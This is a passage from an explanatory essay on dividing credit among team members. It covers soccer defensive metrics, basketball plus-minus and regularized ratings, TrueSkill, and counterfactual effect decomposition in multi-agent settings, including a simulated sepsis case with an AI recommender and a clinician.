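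DEFCON treats shots differently. When an outfield player blocks one, it divides the credit as it does for an interception. When nobody blocks it, the outfield defenders get a penalty whether or not the ball goes in. In one example, the attackers' value was 0.024 before a shot that had a 12.1% chance of going in if nobody blocked it. The defenders share a penalty of 0.024 − 0.121 = −0.097, although the shot missed. This is sensible, since they allowed a good chance and were lucky that the attacker wasted it. However, the credits no longer sum to the change in the attackers' value, because nobody on the defending team is credited for the miss. If a shot is on target, the goalkeeper gets the difference between its chance of going in and the attackers' value afterwards, so saving a shot with a 6.9% chance normally earns 0.069.

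### Busy defenders and expensive defenders

Nobody knows the true value of a player's defending, so Kim and colleagues compared DEFCON's credits with players' market values on Transfermarkt, a website that publishes crowd-sourced estimates of transfer prices. They had data from 564 matches in the Eredivisie, the top Dutch league. They built the models on the 2023–24 season and tested them on 2024–25. For the 46 centre-backs who played at least 900 minutes, the correlations between credit per 90 minutes and the logarithm of market value were:

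| DEFCON score | Correlation with log market value |
|---|---|
| Interceptions, tackles and blocks | −0.596 |
| Conceding few threats | 0.754 |
| Net credit | 0.563 |

Centre-backs who won the ball more often tended to have lower market values. J. Jacobs of Almere City had the highest interception credit, at 0.228 goals per 90 minutes, but ranked 43rd of the 46 centre-backs in market value. He also had a penalty of 0.454 for the threats he conceded. Olivier Boscagli of PSV Eindhoven, worth €20 million, earned 0.117 for interceptions but had a penalty of 0.151.

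Kim and colleagues explain the negative correlation by pointing out that defenders on weak teams face more attacks and so have more opportunities to tackle. This is convincing, but the same argument also weakens the evidence for the other scores. Imagine two equally good defenders, each of whom wins the ball in 10% of the attacks they face and allows a dangerous pass in 20%:

| | Attacks faced per match | Balls won | Dangerous passes allowed |
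|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, on a weak team | 60 | 6 | 12 |
| Mary, on a strong team | 30 | 3 | 6 |

Alice looks better at winning the ball, and Mary at preventing danger. If strong teams are also rich and buy expensive players, market value will correlate negatively with balls won and positively with conceding little, as in the Dutch data, even though the two defenders are equally skilled. The correlation of 0.754 may arise partly because good centre-backs prevent dangerous attacks, but also because expensive centre-backs have good teammates.

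Market value, like salary, depends partly on things such as age and contract length, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Clubs also pay for what a defender does with the ball.

Kim and colleagues report no separate figures for disturbing and deterring, the categories that make DEFCON new, so the published correlations do not test them. The two categories' combined credit, worked out from the other scores, is 0.135 for Jacobs and 0.081 for Boscagli. In this pair at least, credit for positioning also went mainly to the busier defender. Net credit, which includes these categories as well as interceptions, correlates less well with market value than the penalties alone do. If market value is a good standard, the positive credits made the measure worse.

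### Blame and praise

Bischofberger and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler method and much more varied data. The data covered 64 matches from the 2022 men's World Cup, 116 from the German women's Bundesliga and 336 from the 3. Liga, the third tier of German men's soccer, with more than 400,000 passes in total.

Their method divides the pitch into 192 zones and estimates the chance that a team with the ball in each zone will soon score. A pass into a more dangerous zone counts as a defensive failure, and a pass into a less dangerous zone counts as a success. For a dangerous pass, the method assigns *fault* to defenders within five metres of the passer or the receiver, or close to the line between them, and assigns more to those who are closer. For a harmless pass, it assigns *contribution* only to defenders near the passer, because they presumably forced it. A defender who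 intercepts the ball gets all the credit. Several defenders can each get a large part of the same value, so the method lacks the adding-up property.

A defender who wanders out of position can escape fault by being far from the pass. DEFCON has a similar weakness, because it assigns almost no responsibility to a defender who is too far away to win the ball. Bischofberger and colleagues therefore calculated a second set of scores in which blame depends on a player's role. They averaged each role's involvement in defending each kind of pass. In the World Cup, for example, a pass from the left back to the left winger involved the opposing right winger most (0.196), followed by the right wing-back (0.151). Each player then receives the average for their role, wherever they are standing.

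Kylian Mbappé, an attacker known for doing little defending at that World Cup, ranks as the third-best defensive winger in the tournament when fault depends on distance and the third-worst when it depends on role. The role-based score prevents players from avoiding fault by staying far from the play, but it can't distinguish a winger who defends badly from one who is in the right place when a teammate's mistake lets the pass through.

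Bischofberger and colleagues tested the scores on central defenders only, by correlating them with market value and with the "defensive awareness" ratings in the *FIFA* video games, which draw on a worldwide network of scouts. They combined the correlations into a single validity score. Their measures scored about one standard deviation higher than the best measure based on tackles or interceptions. Fault scores generally did better than contribution scores. Many contribution scores had a strong negative correlation with the ratings, so defenders with higher contribution scores tended to have lower ratings.

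Bischofberger and colleagues suggest that defending is fundamentally about avoiding mistakes, because one error can undo a match of good work. They may be right, but two of their other results suggest that team strength explains part of the pattern.

Fault agreed with the ratings much better per 90 minutes than per opposing pass. Dividing by the number of passes should remove the advantage of playing for a team that rarely has to defend. In the example of Alice and Mary, it would make the two defenders equal. If fault per 90 minutes mainly measured skill, this correction should improve the agreement. The correction is imperfect, however, because a team that sits back allows many harmless passes, which lower its defenders' fault per pass. Bischofberger and colleagues acknowledge that fault per 90 minutes penalizes players whose teams spend a lot of time defending.

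The new measures were barely better than interceptions in the 3. Liga, where the teams were more evenly matched. The best team there averaged 2.03 points per match and the worst 0.79, compared with 2.73 and 0.18 in the women's Bundesliga. Bischofberger and colleagues reason that small differences in skill are harder to detect, and that close matches may reward active defending more. But fault would also lose most of its advantage in a league of similar teams if it largely measured the strength of a player's team. Comparing central defenders within the same club would help separate these explanations.

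### What if the defender had marked someone else?

Comparing a defender with another option available at the same moment avoids much of the problem of team strength, because the teammates, the opponents and the ball stay the same. *A Machine Learning Framework for Off Ball Defensive Role and Performance Evaluation* does this for corner kicks, using 14,678 corners from the 2020–21 to 2023–24 English Premier League seasons. Corners suit the method because defenders usually either mark a particular opponent or guard a zone.

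The comparison works as follows:

1. A statistical model infers from the players' movements whom each defender is marking, or whether the defender is guarding a zone. It needs no labels from human experts.
2. The model identifies the attackers whom the defender could plausibly have marked.
3. A neural network estimates each attacker's chance of being the first to touch the ball, given where everyone is standing when the kick is taken.
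4. The method imagines the defender marking each of those attackers in turn, in the positions that markers usually take up, and recalculates the chances.
5. The defender's score is the attackers' combined chance under the best of these alternatives minus their combined chance with the defender's real position.

Suppose Alice stands between two attackers who together have a 25% chance of reaching the ball first. That chance would be 30% if she marked one of them closely and 28% if she marked the other. Her best alternative is to mark the second attacker, so she earns 28 − 25 = 3 percentage points for standing between them. If her position had left them with a 35% chance, she would have earned −7 percentage points.

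This measures Alice's value by her choice of action. It credits her for deterrence even if the attackers' value has not fallen, because she earns the 3 points wherever the ball goes. But the score does not show whether another position would have been even better.

The prediction network is the weakest part of the method. The player who touched the ball first was among its three most likely candidates in 48.07% of corners. Eight analysts from the club Nottingham Forest scored 23.75% on a sample of 30 corners, although they had to judge from still images. The network is clearly useful, but scores like Alice's depend on differences of a few percentage points between its estimates, some of which are for positions that nobody took up.

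A network can be accurate on real corners and still get these hypothetical estimates wrong. Teams tend to mark most closely the attackers they expect the kicker to aim for. Closely marked attackers may therefore often reach the ball first in the training data, which could lead the network to underestimate how much marking hinders them. Its inputs include the players' heights and weights but not how well they head the ball, so it can correct for this only partly. If it does underestimate the effect of marking, the imagined alternatives will look worse than they are, and defenders who leave their opponents free will get too much credit.

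## Can contributions be estimated from team results alone?

One way to avoid judging individual actions is to record only who was playing and how the score changed. A player's *plus-minus* is the number of points the team scored while the player was on court minus the number it conceded. It requires no predicted runs or imagined defensive positions, and a scorekeeper can hardly distort it. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, compared the official record of a February 1988 basketball game between Chicago and Atlanta with the video. Home teams employed the scorekeepers in that era, and the record credits Chicago, the home team, with ten steals, including five by Michael Jordan. The video shows seven, including two by Jordan.

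The drawback of plus-minus is that it rewards players for having good teammates. Suppose a coach tries Bob, Mary and Alice two at a time, for 100 possessions per pair, and that their other teammates and the opponents are always average:

| Pair on court | Team's margin |
|---|---|
| Bob and Mary | +8 |
| Bob and Alice | +6 |
| Mary and Alice | +2 |

Per 100 possessions, Bob's plus-minus is +7, Mary's is +5 and Alice's is +4. These margins would result if Bob were worth 6 points more than an average player, Mary were worth 2 more and Alice were average, in which case Alice's +4 would come entirely from her partners.

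### Adjusting for who else was playing

*Adjusted plus-minus* compares line-ups to remove this effect. Mary's pair does 6 points better with Bob than with Alice, so Bob must be worth 6 more than Alice. Together the two are worth 6, which makes Bob +6 and Alice 0. A regression makes all such comparisons in a league at once. Terner and Franks (2020), in *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball*, trace the method to Rosenbaum's work in 2004 and give the model as:

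home team's margin = home advantage + sum of home players' ratings − sum of away players' ratings + error

Each observation is a *stint*, a stretch of play without substitutions, and the margin is in points per 100 possessions. The regression finds the ratings that minimize the squared errors.

Ratings are relative to an average player rather than an empty spot, because each team always has five players on court. Adding one point to every player's rating would not change any prediction, because each team would gain five points and the gains would cancel out. Analysts therefore set the average rating to zero.

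The comparisons can depend on very little evidence. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) describes a ten-minute game in which five players, A to E, take turns in a team of three. A plays for seven minutes, always with B. B also plays one minute without A, which the team loses by 2 points. The regression rates A at +2 and B at 0. For these two players, the other nine minutes determine only that their ratings add up to +2. If the team had scored one more basket in the minute B played without A, A would be rated 0 and B +2, and nobody else's rating would change.

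### Shrinking ratings towards the average

*Regularized adjusted plus-minus* (RAPM), which Sill introduced to basketball in 2010, reduces this instability with a technique called *ridge regression*. It adds a penalty for large ratings and minimises:

Σ w × (actual margin − predicted margin)² + λ × Σ (rating)²

The first sum runs over stints, each weighted by its number of possessions w, and the second runs over players. A larger λ (lambda) pulls the ratings closer to zero. In matrix form, without the home-advantage term, the solution is b = (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹XᵀWy, where b is the list of ratings, y is the list of margins, W holds the weights and I is the identity matrix. X records who played in each stint, with 1 for a home player, −1 for an away player and 0 for everyone else.

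If only one player's rating is unknown, the formula reduces to the observed margin multiplied by n / (n + λ), where n is the number of possessions. With λ = 2,000, a player whose team does 10 points better than expected over 500 possessions gets a rating of +2. Over 8,000 possessions, the same margin gives +8.

The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that players' true ratings are normally distributed around zero, the average. Given that belief, the most probable ratings after the games are the ridge estimates, with λ equal to the variance of the random scoring divided by the variance of the true ratings. When scores depend more on luck, it takes more evidence to move a player's rating away from the average.

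According to *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026), Sill's version reduced the typical error in predicting the margins of games left out of the estimation from 12.01 to 11.47 points. The predictions used the line-ups that actually played, so nobody could have made them before the games.

### Two players who always appear together

Suppose Bob and Mary play every minute together and their team does 10 points better than the other players' ratings would predict. The results determine only that Bob's and Mary's ratings sum to 10. Ratings of 10 and 0 fit every game exactly as well as 5 and 5.

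Ridge regression still gives a single answer, because the penalty depends on the squares of the ratings. An equal split costs 5² + 5² = 50, while 10 and 0 cost 100. The penalty also shrinks the total a little: with 8,000 possessions and λ = 2,000, each player gets 4.4. Other assumptions would divide the 10 points differently. Ignoring the shrinkage of the total, they give:

| Assumption before seeing the results | Bob | Mary |
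|---|---|---|
| Both are probably average (ordinary ridge) | 5 | 5 |
| Bob's other statistics suggest +4, Mary's suggest 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Both are probably average, but Bob's rating has three times the variance | 7.5 | 2.5 |

A different penalty, the *lasso*, adds up the absolute values of the ratings instead of their squares. The total is 10 for every split in which neither rating is negative, so the lasso can't be used to choose between those splits. Terner and Franks warn that the ratings of players who often share the court are sensitive to such modeling choices.

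Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, defend the equal split. They write that if two central defenders always play together, it is "intuitively correct" to say that the two contribute identically. But the results support a split of 10 and 0 just as well. The Shapley value divides points equally when they are known to need both players, whereas ridge regression does so because the analyst doesn't know who earned them. Bob may be worth 10 points and Mary nothing, and the coach could find out by resting one of them.

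Accurate predictions of later games would not show which split is right either, because all the splits predict the same scores as long as Bob and Mary keep playing together. The predictions differ only when one of the two is injured or sold, which is when a club most needs to know how much each player contributes.

### Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen

The NBA did not systematically record who was on court until the late 1990s. To rate earlier players, Jacobs watched recordings of 2,179 games from the 1984–85 to 1995–96 seasons, about 17% of the schedule, and noted every substitution, possession and point. Michael Jordan came first at +8.86 points per 100 possessions (95% interval 5.80 to 11.91), followed by Magic Johnson at +7.04 (3.61 to 10.47). These intervals overlap, although Jacobs calls Jordan's first place unambiguous on the grounds that his interval overlaps nobody else's.

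Jordan and his Chicago teammate Pippen were on court together in over 90% of their stints in 1991–92. For that season alone, Jordan's interval runs from +0.42 to +17.30 and Pippen's from −5.83 to +11.02. Chicago's most-used line-up, which included both men, outscored opponents by 14.4 points per 100 possessions, but how much of this was due to Pippen remains very uncertain. Bill Cartwright, another member of that line-up, ranks 997th of 1,012 players over the whole period. Jacobs attributes this low ranking largely to the difficulty of separating Cartwright's contribution from Jordan's and Pippen's, and doesn't conclude that he was one of the era's worst players.

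Recordings of famous teams and important games are more likely to survive, which adds an error that the intervals don't include. Projecting the Utah Jazz's record from the logged games would give them about 200 fewer wins over twelve seasons than they had. This is a reason for caution about the most surprising rating, which ranks Utah's star Karl Malone 306th.

Jacobs's choice of penalty, λ, is also questionable. He makes it proportional to the share of a season's games that he logged, so a season with only ten logged games has almost no shrinkage, although a prior matters most when there are few games. He reports that cross-validation, which tests penalties on data left out of the fit, selects nearly identical values. However, one of those values is 562.03, which the search he describes could not have selected because the nearest penalties it tries are about 398 and 631.

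### What a rating includes

The main advantage of these ratings is that they include off-ball help and deterrence, because both affect the score while the player is on court. For this reason, Terner and Franks consider RAPM a key measure of overall value.

The disadvantage is that one number combines a player's own output, the output they enable from teammates and the output they prevent by opponents. Separate ratings for attack and defence isolate the prevented output, but an attacking rating of +5 could still belong to a great scorer or to someone who never scores but helps teammates score more.

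The model also assumes that effects add, so that Mary is worth the same number of points whoever plays with her. In the example of Bob's blow they do not add, because her 10% bonus is worth nothing without him. If all eight possible groups fought equally often, an additive regression would give Mary her Banzhaf value of 5.25 points. But a sensible leader would not send supporters to fight without Bob. If only the four groups that include him fought, her rating would double to 10.5, the average of 10 and 11, solely because of the leader's choice of groups. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* cites work by Ghimire and colleagues that raises this problem for RAPM when teammates' contributions complement one another.

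### Separating scoring from helping

Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Price (2015), in *Productivity Spillovers in Team Production*, separated the two kinds of attacking contribution by using one more fact about each possession: who scored. They analysed 905,378 possessions from four NBA seasons, beginning in 2006–07. Each player has three ratings: *o* for scoring, *s* for helping teammates score and *d* for defending. The chance that player i scores is:

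exp[oᵢ × (1 − Σ teammates' s)] / (exp[Σ defenders' d] + the same expression as the numerator, summed over all five attackers)

Suppose the defenders are average, with d = 0, and five attackers each have o = −1.6 and s = 0. Each attacker scores on 10% of possessions, and the team scores on 50%. Mary then replaces one of them, with the same o but s = 0.1. Her help raises each teammate's chance of scoring to 11% and the team's to 53.5%, but it lowers her own to 9.4% because her teammates finish more of the possessions.

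The method can distinguish the two abilities because a good scorer raises the team's total through their own baskets, while a good helper raises it through their teammates' baskets. This works only if players change teammates, because if the same five always played together, a helper's effect would be indistinguishable from better scoring by the other four.

Arcidiacono and colleagues then calculated what a team's four most-used players would gain from a fifth who was one standard deviation better than average in one respect:

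| Better at | Gain per possession | Gain over 93 possessions, about one game |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.027 points | 2.5 points |
| Defending | 0.021 points | 2.0 points |
| Helping teammates | 0.017 points | 1.6 points |

Helping is worth 63% as much as scoring. The two had a correlation of −0.21, so better scorers tended to be slightly worse helpers. In a version of the model that ignored help, Carmelo Anthony, who shot very often, rated 1.31 standard deviations higher, while Steve Nash, famous for his passing, rated 1.30 lower. Chris Andersen was a below-average scorer but ranked among the ten most effective players, partly because his helping rating was 2.5 standard deviations above average.

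The model also gives the same player different values on different teams, since a helper adds more among good scorers. It predicted that when LeBron James moved from Cleveland to Miami in 2010, his chance of scoring on a possession would fall by 11.8%, while Miami's margin would rise from 0.043 to 0.219 points per possession. His scoring rate fell by 8.5% in his first season there. This is encouraging, but it is only one case and tests the prediction about his scoring rather than the one about his help.

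The helping ratings are less dependable than the scoring ratings. A player's identity explains 83% of the variation in scoring ratings across seasons and teams, but only 50% of the variation in helping ratings. Arcidiacono and colleagues also tried to estimate how much defenders help one another, but gave up because the data did not determine it well.

Over the four seasons, a player one standard deviation better at scoring earned 46% more, while a player one standard deviation better at helping teammates earned about 10% more. Scoring was worth only 1.6 times as much to the team, so these figures suggest that clubs underpaid help by a factor of about three relative to scoring. Arcidiacono and colleagues put the factor above five, but they use an income ratio of 8.7, which does not match the two percentages. In *Production spillovers* (IZA World of Labor), Price suggests that where teams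 rarely change, employers could base more of each person's pay on the team's results, for example through profit sharing. This avoids dividing credit that cannot be separated using the data.

### Ratings for pairs and line-ups

Neither RAPM nor the spillover model accounts for two particular players who work unusually well together. The direct remedy is to give each pair its own rating, which counts only when both are playing. In the example of Bob's blow, a regression with terms for every player, pair and trio would recover the Harsanyi dividends exactly. But a squad of 15 has 105 pairs and 455 trios, many of which hardly ever play together. Josephs and Upton consider the approach unworkable beyond pairs.

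Their alternative, *hypergraph plus-minus*, keeps one rating per player, but its regression includes the total margin of every single player, pair and trio as well as the margin of each full line-up. It can rank combinations of any size, but it doesn't detect special partnerships, because a combination's predicted value is still the sum of its members' ratings. For the Philadelphia 76ers in 2021–22, the top pair was Joel Embiid and James Harden at 22.9. Their individual ratings were 14.1 and 8.9, which sum to the same value apart from rounding.

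A second method in the study does give each combination its own value, and it pulls combinations that share many members towards similar values. Josephs and Upton checked both methods by comparing their player rankings with established statistics, most of which are calculated from recorded events. Agreement with those statistics would be weak evidence for the methods, because they are meant to capture what the statistics miss.

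Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)*, rate whole line-ups. An NBA team uses more than 600 in a season, and the average one has the ball for only about 17 possessions. A line-up that scores 13 points in ten possessions is scoring at a rate of 130 per 100, but one missed three-pointer would have made it 100. L-RAPM therefore replaces the ridge penalty with:

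λ × Σ (line-up's rating − sum of its five players' ratings)²

The prior belief is now that a line-up is as good as its members' individual ratings imply, rather than average. Suppose those ratings sum to +6, λ = 450, and over 50 possessions the line-up has outscored average opponents at a rate of +30. Its rating is (50 × 30 + 450 × 6) / 500 = 8.4. After 1,350 possessions at the same rate, its rating would be 24, because there would be much more evidence that these five play better together than their individual ratings imply.

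Petridis and Pelechrinis used player ratings from the 2022–23 season to predict possessions in 2023–24 week by week. L-RAPM was more accurate than the line-ups' raw ratings, especially for line-ups that had played little. For line-ups that had never played, its error was about 5% lower than if they were assumed to be average. This result supports adding up individual ratings, since a new line-up has no results of its own. The study does not compare L-RAPM with the sum of individual ratings for line-ups that had already played, which would be necessary to show that partnerships matter.

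### Players who rarely appear

Some analysts leave players with few minutes out of the regression because their ratings would be mostly noise. But the stints they played stay in the data, so the regression treats a team with one of them on court as if it had only four players. If that player is weak, the teammates' ratings can come out too low. Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Dummy RAPM*, add ten terms to the model to correct this. Five record whether the home team has exactly one, two, three, four or five excluded players on court, and five do the same for the away team.

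A test on 16 NBA seasons used games up to February to estimate player ratings and predict margins in March and April. Players who averaged under ten minutes per appearance counted as low-minute players. Adding terms for these players reduced the typical error from 12.897 to 12.856 points and improved predictions in 13 of the 16 seasons. With one low-minute player on court, the home team did 1.59 points worse per 100 possessions than its other players' ratings implied.

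The improvement is consistent but tiny. It was only 0.026 points over a model that only rates each player, which could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Even the better model explained only about 18% of the variation in test-game margins. Much of the rest is luck in shooting, which no player rating could predict.

### Why soccer is harder

A basketball game in the data of Watts and colleagues has about 25 stints. A soccer match in the data of Kharrat and colleagues has about six, because teams could make only three substitutions. The soccer data cover 20,868 matches from 11 European leagues over up to eight seasons, but contain only 129,988 stints for 10,983 players, or 12 per player. The 2024–25 basketball season alone provided about 75 per player. Two central defenders may also play almost every minute of a season together, so soccer has many more pairs of players whose contributions the data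 cannot separate.

Goals are also rare, and most stints have none, so Kharrat and colleagues tried two other measures in place of the goal margin. One is the difference in *expected goals*, which adds up each shot's estimated chance of going in. The other is the change in *expected points*, or 3 × the chance of winning + the chance of drawing, which gives more weight to goals in close matches. They left the shooter's ability out of expected goals and the teams' strength out of expected points, for the same reason that Leetify leaves skill out of its win rates.

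The choice of outcome measure affects the ranking. N'Golo Kanté, a defensive midfielder, came first on goals and on expected points, and Lionel Messi came first on expected goals. Averages of the ratings predicted match results about as accurately as bookmakers' odds. This supports the ratings of whole teams, but it is weak evidence that Kharrat and colleagues divided the credit correctly among eleven players who usually appear together.

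### TrueSkill

Online games often record only which team won, but they need a rating for each player to arrange fair matches. Microsoft's TrueSkill infers individual skills from team results. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it in *TrueSkill(TM)* as a generalisation of the Elo ratings used in chess. According to *Extensions of the TrueSkill(TM) Rating System*, it assumes that a player's performance in a match varies at random around their skill, and that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. It also assumes that the team with the higher sum wins, unless the two sums are close enough for a draw.

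The system stores an estimate of each player's skill and a standard deviation that measures the estimate's uncertainty. After a match, it changes each estimate in proportion to the square of that player's standard deviation. Suppose Bob is new and has a standard deviation of 8, while Mary has played for years and has a standard deviation of 2. If they win together, Bob's estimate rises 64/4 = 16 times as much as Mary's, even if Mary won the match almost single-handedly. This is sensible for estimating skill, because Bob's skill is more uncertain, but it doesn't measure how much each player contributed to the win.

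Like plus-minus, TrueSkill counts help that no scoreboard shows, since a good healer's teams win more often. It also assumes that the healer adds the same amount to every team. Online games have an advantage over professional sport because they often group strangers, so each player appears with many different teammates. Friends who always play together lose this advantage. If they start with the same rating and uncertainty, TrueSkill will always rate them equally, regardless of who contributes more.

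## How much of an action's effect passes through teammates' responses?

Team results can show that a player's teams tend to win, but not how one decision changed one game. A decision may help directly or by changing what teammates do. To separate these two effects, an analyst needs a *causal model*, which is a set of rules that produces each event in the game from earlier events and chance.

In such a model, each action depends on the situation, and each new situation depends on the previous one and on everyone's actions. Chance enters through hidden random numbers. Once those numbers are fixed, the rules determine the whole game. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe how to work out what would have happened if a player had acted differently:

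1. Keep the random numbers that produced the actual game.
2. Replace the player's action with the alternative.
3. Run the rules forward again, letting everyone respond to the new situation.

The change in the result is the action's *total effect*. It is a value by choice of action in which teammates can change what they do. If the random numbers are unknown, the analyst samples many sets that fit the actual game and averages the results.

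*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows why the random numbers must stay the same. In a team-game version of its example, Mary goes left or right at random, and Bob copies her 90% of the time. The team scores half a point for each of them who goes right. In the actual game, both went right and the team scored 1 point. Just before Mary chose, Alice made a meaningless gesture. If the analyst changes the gesture and draws fresh random numbers for everything after it, Mary chooses again and the average score falls to 0.5. A random change to Mary's own choice has the same effect, so the gesture looks as important as her decision. If the analyst keeps the original random numbers, changing the gesture has no effect on the score.

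However, a zero does not prove that an action was irrelevant. In about one game in ten, the random numbers make Bob do the opposite of whatever Mary does. The team then scores 0.5 whichever action she chooses, because her direct effect and her effect through Bob cancel out.

### Splitting the total effect

Suppose that Mary did nothing and Bob hit the monster for 100 points. If she had given him her 10% bonus, he would have noticed it and used a stronger attack, worth 150 points before the bonus. The four combinations are:

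| | Bob attacks as he did | Bob attacks as he would have responded |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 100 | 150 |
| Mary's bonus | 110 | 165 |

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the following quantities:

- The *total effect* is 165 − 100 = 65.
- The *total agent-specific effect* is what changes if everyone's later actions respond to the bonus but the bonus itself never reaches the blow. Here it is 150 − 100 = 50.
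- The *state-specific effect* is what changes if the bonus reaches the blow but everyone acts as before. Here it is 110 − 100 = 10.
- The *reverse state-specific effect* starts from the changed game and removes the bonus from the blow, while Bob still responds to it. Here it is 150 − 165 = −15.

The agent-specific and state-specific effects sum to 60. The missing 5 points are Mary's 10% bonus on the extra 50 points from Bob's stronger attack, so they arise only when both the bonus and the response occur. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls such a term a mediated interaction and calculates it as 165 − 150 − 110 + 100 = 5. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) explains that the separate effects add up to the total only when there is no such interaction.

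Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the reverse effect:

total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

This gives 65 = 50 − (−15). The formula is always exact, but it assigns the 5 joint points to the bonus's direct route. Removing Bob's response instead of the bonus would give 10 points to the direct route and 55 to his response, which also sum to 65. The choice between these two splits is a convention, like any division of joint output.

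The convention can determine the entire split between direct and indirect effects. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites the example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and attacks a disease together with them. Neither can fight the disease alone, so the effect through each route by itself is zero, even though the drug works. The formula of Triantafyllou and colleagues would assign the whole cure to the drug's direct route, while the opposite order would assign it all to the proteins.

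### Dividing the agents' part

The agent-specific effect covers everyone's later actions, including those of the player whose action changed. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide it among the players with the Shapley value. For each group of players, they consider what would have happened if its members had responded as they would in the changed game while everyone else repeated their actual actions.

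Suppose Alice would also have responded to Mary's bonus by adding her own 10%. Without Mary's bonus on the blow, Bob's response alone adds 50 points, Alice's alone adds 10, and the two together add 150 × 1.1 − 100 = 65. Bob's Shapley value is 52.5 points and Alice's is 12.5.

These responses come from a full replay, in which all the players can react to one another. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) explain the flaw in a simpler method that blocks the changed action's direct route from the start. In their example, a clinician looks only at the patient when deciding whether to overrule an AI program. Blocking the direct route prevents the program's new treatment from altering the patient, so the clinician has nothing to respond to and the measured effect through the clinician is always zero.

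### The hospital simulation

The 2024 paper applies the decomposition to a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round an AI program recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician accepts it or substitutes another. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

In the published case the treatment failed. At step 10 the program recommended mechanical ventilation, and the clinician agreed. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the estimated chance of success would have been 82%. The total effect of overriding the program is therefore 0.82, which divides as follows:

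| Route | Effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program's later recommendations | about 0.22 | 26.5% |
| The clinician's own later decisions | about 0.16 | 19.1% |
| The patient's state | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| Total | 0.82 | 100% |

The two agents' effects sum to 0.374. Their separate effects can be worked out from the remark that the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding the program if nobody could expect the clinician to foresee its responses. About a quarter of the action's effect therefore passes through the teammate.

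Triantafyllou and colleagues also divide the patient's part among the later steps, and step 13 gets nearly all of it. But the division depends on how much knowing each step's chance events reduces the estimate's uncertainty. It therefore shows where the prediction was uncertain, which may not be where the patient improved. If nothing in the environment or the agents' behaviour were random, the method would not divide this part.

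They then examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, selecting only those with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the clinician and the program differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, so a rule such as the Shapley value is needed to make the shares add up. The clinician's average share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the program more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. This is a reasonable check, but only a badly flawed method would fail it.

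In the earlier study, even with a fairly trusting clinician, nearly 40% of the program's alternative recommendations with a total effect above 0.8 had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician. A recommendation judged by its total effect alone can therefore look excellent because it would have prompted the clinician to step in, even if the recommended treatment was no better.

### A planner who never touches anything

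The purest case of enabled output comes from a second experiment in the 2024 paper. A language model serves as the planner and instructs two actors, who collect coloured objects on a grid and deliver them for points. The planner cannot move anything itself. In the actual run, it told both actors to collect pink objects, and the team scored 183.2 points. In one replay, it told the second actor to collect a green object instead, and the team scored 209.0. The planner's whole effect passed through the second actor, and both state-specific effects were zero.

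Triantafyllou and colleagues also forced the second actor to disobey and take the green object. The total effect was the same, but now part of it went through the environment, because coloured squares carry smaller penalties for an actor with a matching object. The agent-specific and ordinary state-specific effects again did not add up to the total, because the green object reduces penalties only on the green route, and that route carries high penalties for an actor with a pink object.

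The planner responded to the disobedience by sending the actor to the green delivery point, but the Shapley division gave the planner nothing and the second actor the entire agent-specific effect. The planner's response adds nothing in this calculation because the actor repeats its old movements if only the planner responds, and already moves as the new instruction requires if only the actor responds. The method therefore credits whoever finally acts on the environment, much as a damage meter does. To measure the effect of a captain's call, an analyst should change the call itself and calculate the total effect of that change.

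### What data cannot settle

A replay needs the right random numbers, but ordinary data do not determine how luck would have carried over to the changed game. Suppose Bob's attack lands 60% of the time without Mary's help and 80% of the time with it. If he attacked without her help and missed, we cannot determine from these rates whether he would have hit with it.

| Assumption about luck | Chance that he would have hit |
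|---|---|
| Good luck without help is also good luck with it | 50% |
| His luck with help is unrelated to his luck without it | 80% |
| Help would have rescued every miss, but spoiled some hits | 100% |

All three assumptions imply the same hit rates, 60% and 80%, so neither more attacks nor even a perfect experiment on Mary's help could distinguish between them.

Triantafyllou and colleagues settle this by assuming *noise monotonicity*. The analyst orders each variable's possible values, and a higher random number may never produce a lower value in the same circumstances. Suppose Bob's random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He hits without help if it is above 40, and with help if it is above 20. If he missed without help, his number was 40 or less. Half of those numbers are above 20, so there is a 50% chance that he would have hit with help.

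The assumption is hard to test, because a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the data from any decision process of this kind. The order of the values is obvious for a hit and a miss, but less obvious for eight treatments or a patient's many possible conditions. In the 2023 study, the wrong order could cause large errors, although reversing the right order did little harm. The 2024 study repeated the sepsis experiments with five other random orders and found similar average results. This supports the general pattern, but an average over thousands of actions can stay the same while the figures for one patient change.

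A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that any compatible causal model allows. For Bob's attack, these are 50% and 100%. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in the estimated chances.

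If a video game stores its random numbers, a program can replay the monster's behaviour exactly, but it would still need a model of how human teammates would have responded.

### When somebody else would have done it

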